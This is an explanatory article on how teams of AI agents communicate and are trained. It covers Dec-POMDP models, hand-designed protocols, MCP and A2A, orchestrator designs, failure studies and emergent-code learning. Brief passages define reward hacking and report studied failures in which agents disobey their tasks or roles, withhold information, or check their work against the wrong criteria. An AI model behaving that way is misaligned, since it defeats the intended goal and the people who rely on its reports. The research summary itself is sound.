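# Why teams of AI agents still run on hand-designed protocols and rewards

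## What are a protocol and a reward in a team of AI agents?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. Some are teams of language models, in which one model plans a piece of software, several write parts of it and another runs the tests. Others are fleets of warehouse robots or networks of sensors. In every case, someone has to decide how the agents exchange information and what counts as success. The team's *protocol* is the set of rules for who may send what to whom, when, and what each message means. The *reward function* scores behaviour during training, and the agents learn to increase that score.

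In most systems in use, people write both. People write a *hand-designed protocol* before the agents run, whereas a *learned protocol* arises from training, with no meanings assigned in advance. Researchers have pursued learned protocols for decades, and the idea is appealing because good rules for a team are hard to write. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives the example of robots that clear rubbish from an office. Small bins need one robot and large bins need several. Each robot knows its own battery level but has only a rough idea of which bins are full. The book argues that an engineer might write sensible rules for a single robot and still be unable to predict how several robots would perform together.

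### Agents, policies and reinforcement learning

An *agent* is a program that observes, chooses actions and pursues an objective over several steps. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions and messages based on what it has observed. A small agent's policy may be a table or a small neural network. If the agent is a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the text so far.

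Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a new observation and a number (the reward), and the training algorithm changes the policy so that behaviour with a high total reward becomes more frequent. The total usually gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a run that pays $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ has the return $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

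Some algorithms work through estimates of value. Q-learning, the best known, keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for the return that should follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it corrects that number towards what has just happened:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks at random to keep exploring. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. They are the usual choice for language models, where an action is a stretch of text and the reward may be as simple as whether the model's code passes a unit test.

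A reward function measures only what someone has managed to put into a formula. The *global objective*, the group outcome the designer wants, may include much more. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in ways the designer did not intend.

### A scout and a driver

For example, a team might have two agents, a scout and a driver. A goal lies in one of four sectors of a field, each equally likely. The scout sees which sector holds the goal, but the driver does not and must choose one to drive to. Before the driver leaves, the scout may send it one of four symbols (A, B, C or D), which carries 2 bits. Both agents receive 1 if the driver reaches the right sector and 0 otherwise. This is a *team reward*, a single score for the group's result that every agent receives. The pair succeeds every time if they share a code with a different symbol for each sector, compared with a quarter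 of the time if the driver ignores the scout.

Research on how languages arise makes heavy use of such set-ups, called Lewis games or referential games. *A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2024) describes them as games in which a sender knows a target and a receiver must identify it, or act on it, from the sender's signal.

### The standard model of a cooperative team

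Researchers usually describe a cooperative team as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the actions just taken. "Partially observable" means that agents do not see that state directly, and "decentralised" that each agent acts on its own observations alone. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists nine elements, which the scout and the driver fill as follows:

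- A set of agents, $I$: the scout and the driver.
- A set of states, $S$, with probabilities for the starting state: the goal's sector and whose turn it is. Each sector has a starting probability of one quarter.
- A set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$: four symbols for the scout, four destinations for the driver. Actions out of turn have no effect.
- A transition function, $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that the joint action $a$ of all the agents turns state $s$ into state $s'$: the turn passes to the driver and the goal stays where it is.
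- A reward function, $R(s, a)$, a single number for the whole team: 1 if the driver, on its turn, picks the goal's sector.
- A set of observations $O_i$ for each agent: the goal's sector for the scout, the symbol for the driver.
- An observation function, the probability of each observation given the joint action and the new state. On a clean channel the driver always receives the symbol that the scout sent. On a noisy one, an A sometimes arrives as a B.
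- A horizon, $H$, the number of steps: two.
- The discount factor, $\gamma$, which can be 1 in so short a task.

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one policy for each agent. Each policy maps that agent's own history of observations and actions to its next action. The best joint policy has the highest expected return.

In the toy example, the scout must choose a symbol for each of four sightings, so it has $4^4 = 256$ deterministic policies. The driver also has 256, which makes 65,536 pairs. Of these, 24 always succeed, one for each way of matching four symbols to four sectors. The number of policies grows very quickly with the length of the task, because a policy must specify an action for every possible history. By Amato's formula, an agent with four actions and four observations has about $10^{205}$ policies over just five steps. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete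 in general, so the computation time can grow doubly exponentially in the worst case. If every agent could see the whole state, the time would grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The same model covers language models. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) treat the prompt an agent receives as its observation and its whole response as one action. They also split the state into a part the system can access and a part that stays hidden with the user. They compute the reward from the accessible part alone, so it excludes anything the user wants but has not disclosed.

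### Where messages enter

An agent sends a message as an action, and its teammates receive it as an observation. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), each agent chooses an environment action, which changes the world, and a communication action at every step. Other agents observe the communication action, but it has no direct effect on the world or the reward, so a message in these tasks can affect the reward only by changing what a teammate does.

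Other models handle communication differently. In *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team* (2025), a study of language-model agents in simulated physical environments, broadcasting a message is an action like grabbing an object or walking somewhere, so an agent uses up a turn to send one. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) defines an extension called the Dec-POMDP-Com, which includes an alphabet of messages and a cost for each, with zero cost for silence. Amato points out that an ordinary Dec-POMDP can express all of this by adding the messages to the action and observation sets and subtracting their cost from the reward.

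Protocol design matters because the channels between agents carry limited information. If agents could send unlimited messages instantly and without noise, the best protocol would be for every agent to send everything it observed at every step, and the team could act as a single agent with many bodies. If the scout had one bit instead of two, no code could bring the driver to the right sector more than half the time, and someone would have to decide which distinctions to drop. Language models can send long messages, but a recipient's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, still sets a limit.

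### Designing the code and learning it

A hand-designed protocol for the scout and the driver fits in four rules:

1. After seeing the goal, the scout sends one symbol to the driver. The driver sends nothing.
2. A means north-west, B north-east, C south-west and D south-east.
3. The driver waits for the symbol and then drives to the sector it stands for.
4. If no symbol arrives within a minute, the driver stays put and alerts a person.

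Learning a protocol here would mean removing the second rule and the driver's instruction to obey it. The scout would start by sending symbols at random and the driver by picking sectors at random, and training would adjust both policies using only the team reward of one or zero. If training succeeded, the pair would settle on one of the 24 perfect codes, with no reason to prefer A for north-west over any other choice. It might not succeed, because a good symbol brings no reward until the driver happens to read it correctly.

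Language models complicate the choice between design and learning. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three origins for the meaning of messages: people can define it by hand, it can emerge from interaction under a reward, or the agents can inherit it from pretraining on human text. A language-model scout can write "the goal is in the north-west" without anyone having written a codebook for that sentence or trained the pair to understand it. But knowing English is not enough for the scout to know whom to write to, how often, or when the job is over.

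Meaning is therefore one decision among several, and people or training can settle each of them separately.

| Decision | A designer's choice for the scout and driver | What training or search could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | One scout, one driver | Whether a second scout is worth its cost |
| Who talks to whom | Scout to driver only | Which teammate should get each message |
| Message format | One of four symbols, once | How long a message should be |
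| Message meaning | A for north-west, and so on | Which symbol goes with which sector |
| Division of work | The scout looks, the driver drives | Which agent should take which job |
| When to stop | After one trip | When more looking or talking no longer pays |
| Team reward | 1 for the right sector, 0 otherwise | A score that fits people's judgements of past runs |
| Individual rewards | None | A separate score for the scout's message |

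An *individual reward*, in the last row, is a score computed separately for one agent.

Few systems learn more than a couple of these rows. Zhu and colleagues, who sort the field along nine dimensions of their own, observe that most research models only one or a few aspects of communication and picks defaults for the rest. The methods in Amato's survey fit that description. IC3Net, for small reinforcement-learning agents, adds a learned gate that controls whether an agent sends a message. TarMAC learns to direct messages to the teammates who need them, and RODE learns roles by grouping actions with similar effects. Foerster and colleagues let their agents learn what messages mean, but the task fixes the channel and its capacity. In CoELA, a language model decides when a message is worth sending by choosing from a menu of plans that includes sending one. Hand-written controllers then carry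 out the plan it picks.

Designers of language-model teams sometimes see a fixed protocol as an advantage. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) describes a team of planner, writer, reviewer, coder and tester that can only choose from a short list of actions, such as "plan", "unit-test" and "finalize". According to the paper, fixing who may speak, to whom and with what budget reduces idle chatter and makes it easier to work out which agent, message or action caused a good or bad result, a problem called *credit assignment*. So the claim that "the agents learned to communicate" may be true even when people made nearly every decision in the table.

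### Training together, acting apart

The most common way to train a cooperative team is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the algorithm may use information that no single agent will have later, such as every agent's observations and policy, or the true state of the world. After training, each agent acts on its own history and any messages it receives. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to the team decision theory of the 1950s and 1960s, in which an analyst plans for the whole team and gives each member a part of the plan.

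A frequent form uses a *critic*, a second network that estimates the return the team can expect from here on. Suppose that the scout has seen the goal in the north-west and that the pair is halfway to a code. The critic, which sees both agents' histories, puts the chance of success at 0.4. The scout sends A, which the driver already tends to read as north-west, and the critic's estimate rises to 0.7. The training signal for that step is

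$$r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t) = 0 + 0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3,$$

where $V(h_t)$ is the critic's estimate given the joint history $h_t$, and $\gamma$ is 1. The signal is positive, so the algorithm makes the scout more likely to send A the next time it sees the goal there. It can do so before the driver has moved. After training the engineers discard the critic, and the scout and the driver run without it.

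One alternative is a single controller that chooses every agent's action during training and in use, but it needs constant communication, and its set of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The other is for each agent to learn alone, treating its teammates as part of the environment. This is the only option when nobody can bring the agents together in a simulator or laboratory beforehand, but it is difficult because the environment keeps changing as the teammates learn. Centralised training avoids some of that difficulty but assumes that one party controls the whole team while it learns.

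### One objective or several

A Dec-POMDP has a single reward function, so all the agents have the same goal. A partially observable stochastic game is more general because each agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i$. Zhu and colleagues note that the game reduces to a Dec-POMDP when all the $R_i$ are identical.

Agents can have separate rewards and still work toward the same goal. In Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies, a method Amato also covers, a manager agent picks subgoals from a hand-designed list, and each worker gets a reward for reaching its assigned subgoal. This is no longer a Dec-POMDP because the rewards differ, but the designer still uses them to train the team for one global objective.

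Agents that serve different users may have conflicting goals. Two scheduling assistants may both want a meeting to happen while each pushes for the hour that suits its own client, and the pair has no global objective unless a third party supplies one. Conflict also affects whether agents can trust each other's messages. If the scout worked for a rival and gained whenever the driver missed the goal, it would gain by breaking any code the driver trusted, so a sensible driver would ignore the symbols and go back to being right a quarter of the time. The agents that Foerster and colleagues trained had no such conflict, and neither did the language models in the Dec-POMDP of Chen, Liu and Amato, because each team shared one reward.

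## How are multi-agent systems built today?

The scout and the driver have fixed jobs. Larger teams also have to decide who does what as the work comes in, and people have written rules for this since at least 1980, when the computer scientist Reid Smith published the Contract Net protocol. It works like tendering for a building job. Suppose a warehouse has three robots and a pallet to move:

1. Announce. The program that needs the job done, the manager, sends every robot a description of the task, the conditions for taking part, the form a bid must take and a deadline. Here the task is a pallet at bay 7, the robot must be able to lift 200 kg, and a bid is the number of seconds until arrival.
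2. Bid. One robot offers 40 seconds and another 65. The third has a low battery and stays silent.
3. Award. The manager picks the 40-second bid and tells that robot it has the contract.
4. Report. The robot sends progress messages and then a final result. It can also become a manager itself and put part of the job out to tender.

A hand-designed protocol can still be flexible. When robots bid for jobs, people fix the procedure and what a bid measures, but they don't decide beforehand which robot will move a pallet. The robots cannot account for anything people leave out of the design. For example, if bids measure only seconds, the nearest robot may win the job even if it is the only one that can work in the cold store, where the next job is waiting.

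### From agent languages to MCP and A2A

In the early 1990s researchers began to design general languages for messages between programs. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) labels each message with a "performative", a word such as "ask" or "tell" that specifies the kind of act. Its successor, FIPA-ACL, gives every message a formal structure with fields for sender, receiver and content. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes FIPA-ACL as the first organised attempt at a standard for the wider agent community. Because the performative covers only the kind of act, two programs also needed a shared vocabulary to interpret the content, and someone had to write one for each subject. Language models can already interpret English, which makes much of that work unnecessary.

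Today's standards mostly deal with connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, specifies how an application finds out what tools a server offers, calls one and receives the result. MCP originally connected a single application to a program on the same computer (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). The July 2026 version drops the opening handshake and the lasting session. Developers download the main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *The 2026-07-28 Specification*). In November the maintainers moved to two releases a year so that developers would know when the rules will stop changing (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

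Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, is a protocol for communication between agents. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills. Another agent can then send it a task, follow the task's status and collect the output.

Neither standard specifies much about how a team should work. With A2A, a driver from one manufacturer could find a scout from another and ask where the goal is. But the standard doesn't specify how precise the answer should be, whether the scout should mention that the road is flooded, or when the scout should stop looking.

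MCP may also expand into messaging between agents, which A2A already handles. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published in August, lists it as the first priority. Sander and colleagues classified nine protocols and found no universally accepted standard. They expect short-term pressure towards protocols that cover both agents and tools. Two of the nine let agents negotiate a message format while they run, so the designer doesn't have to choose one, and the agents need no training to do this.

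### One run, from brief to merged result

Many teams of language models have an *orchestrator*, which divides and assigns the work, and *subagents*, which carry it out. A well-documented example is the research system Anthropic described in 2025. A user might ask it which of twelve countries subsidise heat pumps and how much a household can get.

The orchestrator plans the search and splits the countries into four groups. For each group it writes a brief to find the current national subsidy, with the amount, the conditions and an official source, and to ignore regional schemes. Four subagents start at the same time, each with only its instructions and its brief in its context window. They search separately and each returns a page of findings. The orchestrator compares the four reports, sends a subagent back to look if a figure is missing, and writes a single answer. A separate pass then adds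 the citations. The usual number of subagents is three to five, according to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*.

The orchestrator does not read everything its subagents read, so if one of them finds that a scheme closes in March but leaves this out of its report, the final answer will probably leave it out too.

The model chose how to split the countries and what to put in the briefs, but people had written the instructions it followed. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes part of the orchestrator's prompt: "You MUST use parallel tool calls for creating multiple subagents". The prompt then gives three as a typical number. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also relies on written descriptions. According to Anthropic's documentation, each subagent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, and Claude delegates a task to a subagent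 when the task matches that subagent's description. This is similar to Contract Net, except that the subagents don't bid for tasks.

Schmid (2026), in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, ranks four patterns by how much control the main agent keeps. In the simplest, the main agent calls a subagent as a function. Looser patterns allow pools of long-lived workers, or agents that message each other directly. Staying near the simple end has a practical advantage. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they meet as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

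### How much do people really design?

Few companies publish enough for outsiders to check how their systems are built. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) examines the public material available up to 4 May 2026 on three products: Kimi Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two coding products, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. The table below lists what that material shows about each decision from the scout-and-driver example. "Designed" means people fixed the decision, and "trained" means reinforcement learning shaped it. "Undisclosed" means the public material does not show whether training played a part.

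| Decision | Kimi Agent Swarm | OpenAI Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Trained | Undisclosed | Designed list of subagents, which users can extend |
| Who talks to whom | Designed | Designed | Designed |
| Message format | Designed | Designed | Designed |
| Message meaning | Mostly from pretraining | Mostly from pretraining | Mostly from pretraining |
| Division of work | Trained | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
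| When to stop | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Team reward | Designed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Individual rewards | Designed, for the orchestrator | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Only Moonshot has documented a trained orchestrator. Its policy can create subagents as one of its actions, and training rewards this using a formula that people wrote. The public material on Codex and Claude Code mainly describes the *harness*, the software around a model that sets its tools, message formats, permissions and checks.

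The claim that hand design dominates is therefore well supported for a team's structure, meaning who can talk to whom and in what format. For delegation, the claim rests partly on missing information, since ten of the 24 entries are undisclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic may well train their models to delegate. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude is getting better at deciding when to hand a task to a fresh context. Such training could explain that improvement, but so could better models in general. Zhang also left out popular frameworks for building teams, such as AutoGen and CrewAI, partly because their public records disclose no reinforcement learning.

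### Why engineers write the rules

Written rules are easier to repair than learned behavior. In ChatDev, a framework in which language models play the staff of a software company, the product officer sometimes ended conversations without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, changed the workflow to give the chief executive the final say, and the success rate rose by 9.4% with the same model. They could do this because the roles and the order of speaking were written down. If the agents had learned from a reward when to stop, the developers would have had no such rule to edit and would probably have had to train them again.

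Engineers can also change the model a team runs on without redesigning the team. Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT, another simulated software company, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. A trained team is harder to modify. Zhang points out that the harness determines both what a model sees and what it can do, so fine-tuning through a different harness in practice produces a different policy. A company that trained its agents together might have to repeat some of the training whenever it changed a tool or bought a newer model.

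When agents come from different companies, some agreement in advance is hard to avoid, which is the main argument for standards like A2A. Fixed roles also let an engineer limit the damage an agent can do. For example, a Claude Code subagent that only needs to read files can have no permission to change them. People can also supervise a team more easily if they can read its messages.

Designed protocols make a team of agents easier to maintain, but not necessarily better at its task. Companies may reasonably accept somewhat worse results in exchange for easier maintenance.

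### How designed teams fail

Cemri and colleagues found that seven open-source multi-agent frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. To find out why, six experts read 150 traces, which are complete records of a team's run and averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They sorted the problems into 14 failure modes in three groups, a scheme called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy).

Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, refining the definitions as they went, and reached an agreement of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa. This measure corrects for lucky agreement:

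$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

OpenAI's o1 model labeled most of the 1,642 traces. It matched 94% of the human experts' labels, and its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. Together, the two figures imply that about 74% agreement would be expected by chance, which is high because most traces lack most failures. The model also missed about a quarter of the failures that people had marked. The percentages below, which are shares of all recorded failures, are therefore approximate.

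| Group | Failure modes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps 15.7%; not recognising that the task is complete 12.4%; disobeying the task 11.8%; losing the conversation history 2.8%; disobeying a role 1.5% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; guessing instead of asking 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% | 32.4% |
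| Verification | Checking wrongly 9.1%; checking too little or not at all 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% | 23.5% |

In almost a fifth of the failures, the team either quit early or did not notice it had finished. Zhang found no explicit reinforcement-learning method for deciding when to stop, though a fixed rule looks poorly suited to that decision.

In one trace, a phone agent had the required username format but did not pass it on to its supervisor, and the supervisor did not request it, so the login failed repeatedly. Better message formats would not have helped much, since both agents were in the same framework and wrote plain English. Cemri and colleagues argue that protocols like MCP and A2A cannot prevent such failures, because an agent has to work out what information its teammate needs.

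Multi-agent systems often check their work against the wrong criteria. ChatDev wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review but did not follow the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the purpose of the task, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a pipeline whose later stages output a confident probability without verifying that the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

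Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not fix these teams. Their two repairs support this, since neither changed the model. But one of their own comparisons is evidence against it. With the same MetaGPT design, GPT-4o had 39% fewer "system design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of what MAST counts as bad design must be a weakness of the model. The models in the study are now old, and repeated steps and forgotten instructions are probably rarer with current ones.

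### Does the task need a team?

A team can also fail because the work did not need one. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 subagents beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. But the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, according to The AI Engineer. A single agent with a similar token budget might have closed much of the gap. With the later Opus 4.6, subagents added only 2.8% to the best single-agent runs on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches.

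Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held the budget equal. They begin with an argument from information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in its context, and $M$ the messages that a team would produce from $C$. The data processing inequality then gives

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more about the answer than the material it summarises. The inequality assumes a reader that makes perfect use of $C$, however. Real models lose track of facts in long or cluttered contexts, so a team with well-chosen summaries might catch up.

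Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require chaining several facts together. With 500 tokens for thinking, the single agent answered 39.0% correctly on average, compared with 38.0% for agents that debated and 34.2% for subagents working on parallel subtasks. Most of the teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but the models could hardly reason with so few. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best. This advantage is modest, but it requires no additional resources.

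Many published gains come from comparing a team with one answer from one model. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies to see what happens when the single model may also answer several times and take a vote. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote over five answers 74.7%, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The five answers in the vote were the debate's own first round, so the agents would have done better to vote without discussion. Across the nine studies, teams scored about 4 percentage points below baselines that had several samples or a matched budget. In most of these tests, every agent saw the same question, so the agents had no private information to share.

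Results vary far more when agents have to use tools and act over many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. On financial analysis, where the parts of the task are fairly separate, a team with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game, where each step depends on the last, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task. Agents that worked without contact amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked their work.

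Anthropic now recommends fewer subagents to many of its business customers. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that a single agent that loads instructions and tools as needed frequently produced better results than a team, often at lower cost and with less delay. Companies had tended to give each department its own subagent, copying the organisation chart. KIberblick's summary, *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), says that details were lost at each handover and that departments tested their own subagents while nobody measured the whole system. This evidence comes from Anthropic's own projects with unnamed customers, so it is weaker than the controlled studies, but it agrees with them. Anthropic would still use subagents when a growing context measurably hurts a single agent's performance, when tasks can run in parallel, or when one agent struggles with too many tools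 or conflicting instructions.

Merging a team into one agent removes the need for a protocol, whether designed or learned. But a company can merge only agents it controls, not a supplier's agent, which has its own owner and private data. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures specific to teams whose agents have different owners, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

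## Why do agents seldom discover a useful code by trial and error?

Agents that cannot merge into one need some way to share what they know. Even a code as small as the scout and driver's, with four sectors and four symbols, is hard to learn by trial and error, because neither agent can learn its half alone. The right symbol for the scout to send depends on how the driver reads it, and the right reading depends on what the scout sends. This is the problem of *joint exploration*, in which sender and receiver must stumble on matching behaviour at the same time before either earns a reward.

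### How rare is a working code?

Most of the 65,536 pairs of deterministic rules do badly:

| Sectors the pair gets right | Pairs of rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 1,440 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 13,968 | 21.3% |
| 1 | 33,184 | 50.6% |
| 0 | 16,920 | 25.8% |

On average, a pair gets one sector in four right, which the driver could manage by ignoring the scout. Only one pair in 2,731 gets all four right, and the odds worsen quickly as the code grows. With two sectors and two symbols, the basic example in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), one pair in eight is perfect. With eight of each, it is about one in seven billion.

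However, an algorithm could improve a code piece by piece instead of guessing whole codes at random, because a pair that gets two sectors right gets a higher reward than a pair that gets one. Whether it does depends on whether the reward guides it at the start.

### Why random agents learn nothing from each other

Suppose that training begins with both agents acting uniformly at random. Let $\pi(m|s)$ be the probability that the scout sends symbol $m$ when the goal is in sector $s$, and $\rho(s|m)$ the probability that the driver goes to $s$ after receiving $m$. The expected reward is

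$$J = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s}\sum_{m} \pi(m|s)\,\rho(s|m).$$

If the goal is in the north-west, the driver gets there a quarter of the time whichever symbol the scout sends, so the scout's expected policy gradient is zero. The driver's is zero too, because after any symbol the goal is still equally likely to be in any sector.

To see what it takes to get away from this point, let $u_{sm}$ be the amount by which $\pi(m|s)$ differs from one quarter, and $v_{ms}$ the amount by which $\rho(s|m)$ does. The expected reward becomes

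$$J = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s}\sum_{m} u_{sm}\,v_{ms}.$$

The sum multiplies the scout's departures from randomness by the driver's. If either agent is still random, nothing the other does can change the reward. Suppose both have drifted towards the same code. The scout sends the right symbol 28% of the time and each of the others 24%, and the driver reads each symbol correctly 28% of the time and in each of the other ways 24%. Success rises from 25% to 25.12%. If they had drifted towards codes that disagree about every symbol, success would have fallen slightly.

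Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. The sender's messages carry no information, the receiver ignores them, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Such equilibria exist in cheap-talk games, where messages are not binding and don't directly affect payoffs. In Crawford and Sobel's classic 1982 model of cheap talk, the receiver has some reason to distrust the sender because their interests differ somewhat. But babbling is also possible when interests are identical, as they are for the scout and the driver.

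In their game, however, babbling is fragile. Random draws soon bias how the driver reads the symbols. Once it reads A as north-west 28% of the time, A is the scout's best symbol for the north-west, and each agent then has a reason to strengthen the bias. Having four symbols is not much of an obstacle in itself either. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026), four learning algorithms played a game with four types of sender, four signals and four responses, and all of them found the informative equilibrium in every run. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, was noticeably slower than the rest. The payoffs in that game single out one code, whereas the scout and the driver have 24 equally good ones.

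Babbling is much harder to leave when the driver has a good guess without the scout. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a task has a single best policy without communication, the receiver should ignore messages that are close to random. Suppose the goal is in the north-west 40% of the time and in each of the other three sectors 20% of the time. Without information from the scout, the driver goes north-west. The scout then begins to favour message B when the goal is in the north-east, but still sends B at random, a quarter of the time, when the goal is elsewhere. If $p$ is the probability that the scout sends B when the goal is in the north-east, the driver should go north-east after a B only if $0.2\,p > 0.4 \times 0.25$, which requires $p$ to be more than one half. Below that threshold, the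 driver does better by ignoring B, so the scout gains nothing from favouring it.

Many algorithms make a useful code harder to discover by giving agents a small bonus for acting randomly. The bonus keeps them exploring, but it also pushes the scout back towards sending random messages.

### What changes when gradients pass through the channel

The experimental evidence comes mostly from small networks that start with no language at all. Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of training them.

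In *reinforced inter-agent learning* (RIAL), each agent uses Q-learning, with one set of Q-values for its environment actions and another for its messages. When a scout trained this way sends A and the trip fails, it learns of the failure but not whether B would have worked better or whether the driver paid attention to the symbol.

*Differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL) gives the sender more to go on. For a one-bit message it works like this:

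1. During training, the sender's network outputs a real number instead of a symbol.
2. The software adds random noise to the number and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. The receiver's network takes the result as an input and estimates the value of each of its actions.
4. Once the reward is in, the training algorithm computes the receiver's error and traces it back through the receiver's network, through the message and into the sender's network.
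5. After training, the sender transmits 1 if its number is above zero and 0 otherwise.

The fourth step is an application of the chain rule. If $L$ is the receiver's squared error, $Q$ its value estimate, $m$ the message and $\theta$ the sender's weights, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}\cdot\frac{\partial Q}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}.$$

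The middle factor measures how the receiver's estimate would have changed if the message had been slightly different. RIAL has no equivalent.

Foerster and colleagues show the effect in a small game where each agent has a private digit and the reward is +1 or −1, depending on the digits and the receiver's action. Until a code exists, every message earns zero on average, so a RIAL sender has an expected error of zero and learns nothing. DIAL multiplies each +1 or −1 by the receiver's sensitivity to the message, which varies with what the receiver saw and did, so the terms no longer cancel. The sender would still learn nothing if the receiver ignored messages completely, but a newly initialised network nearly always reacts a little to all its inputs.

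The noise matters too, because it makes the messages settle into two well-separated clusters. Without it, the sender could come to rely on small differences between messages that the rounding in the last step would erase.

Foerster and colleagues tested RIAL and DIAL on a riddle in which prisoners can communicate only through a light switch. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate. In another task, two agents sent each other one bit at a time to identify handwritten digits. DIAL reached optimal performance, but RIAL failed to learn. DIAL did best when all the agents used copies of one network.

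A gradient cannot pass through a hard choice between symbols, but later researchers have found other ways around this problem. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) mentions Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the choice with a smooth approximation during training.

All such methods need access to both networks at once. Eccles and colleagues object that this effectively models several agents as a single entity. Two companies that will not open their models to each other cannot use these methods.

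### Paying agents to signal and to listen

Eccles and colleagues kept their agents separate and added two terms to the training objective. The signalling term encourages a sender to say different things in different situations. It builds on the mutual information between the message $m$ and the sender's experience $x$:

$$I(m;x) = H(m) - H(m|x).$$

$H(m)$ measures how varied the messages are overall, and $H(m|x)$ measures how random they remain once the sender's experience is known. A babbling scout that uses its four symbols equally often scores 2 − 2 = 0 bits, and a scout with a perfect code scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Maximising this difference directly gave poor results, so Eccles and colleagues aimed for a moderate value of $H(m|x)$ instead of zero. The listening term encourages the receiver's action probabilities to differ from an estimate of what they would be without the message.

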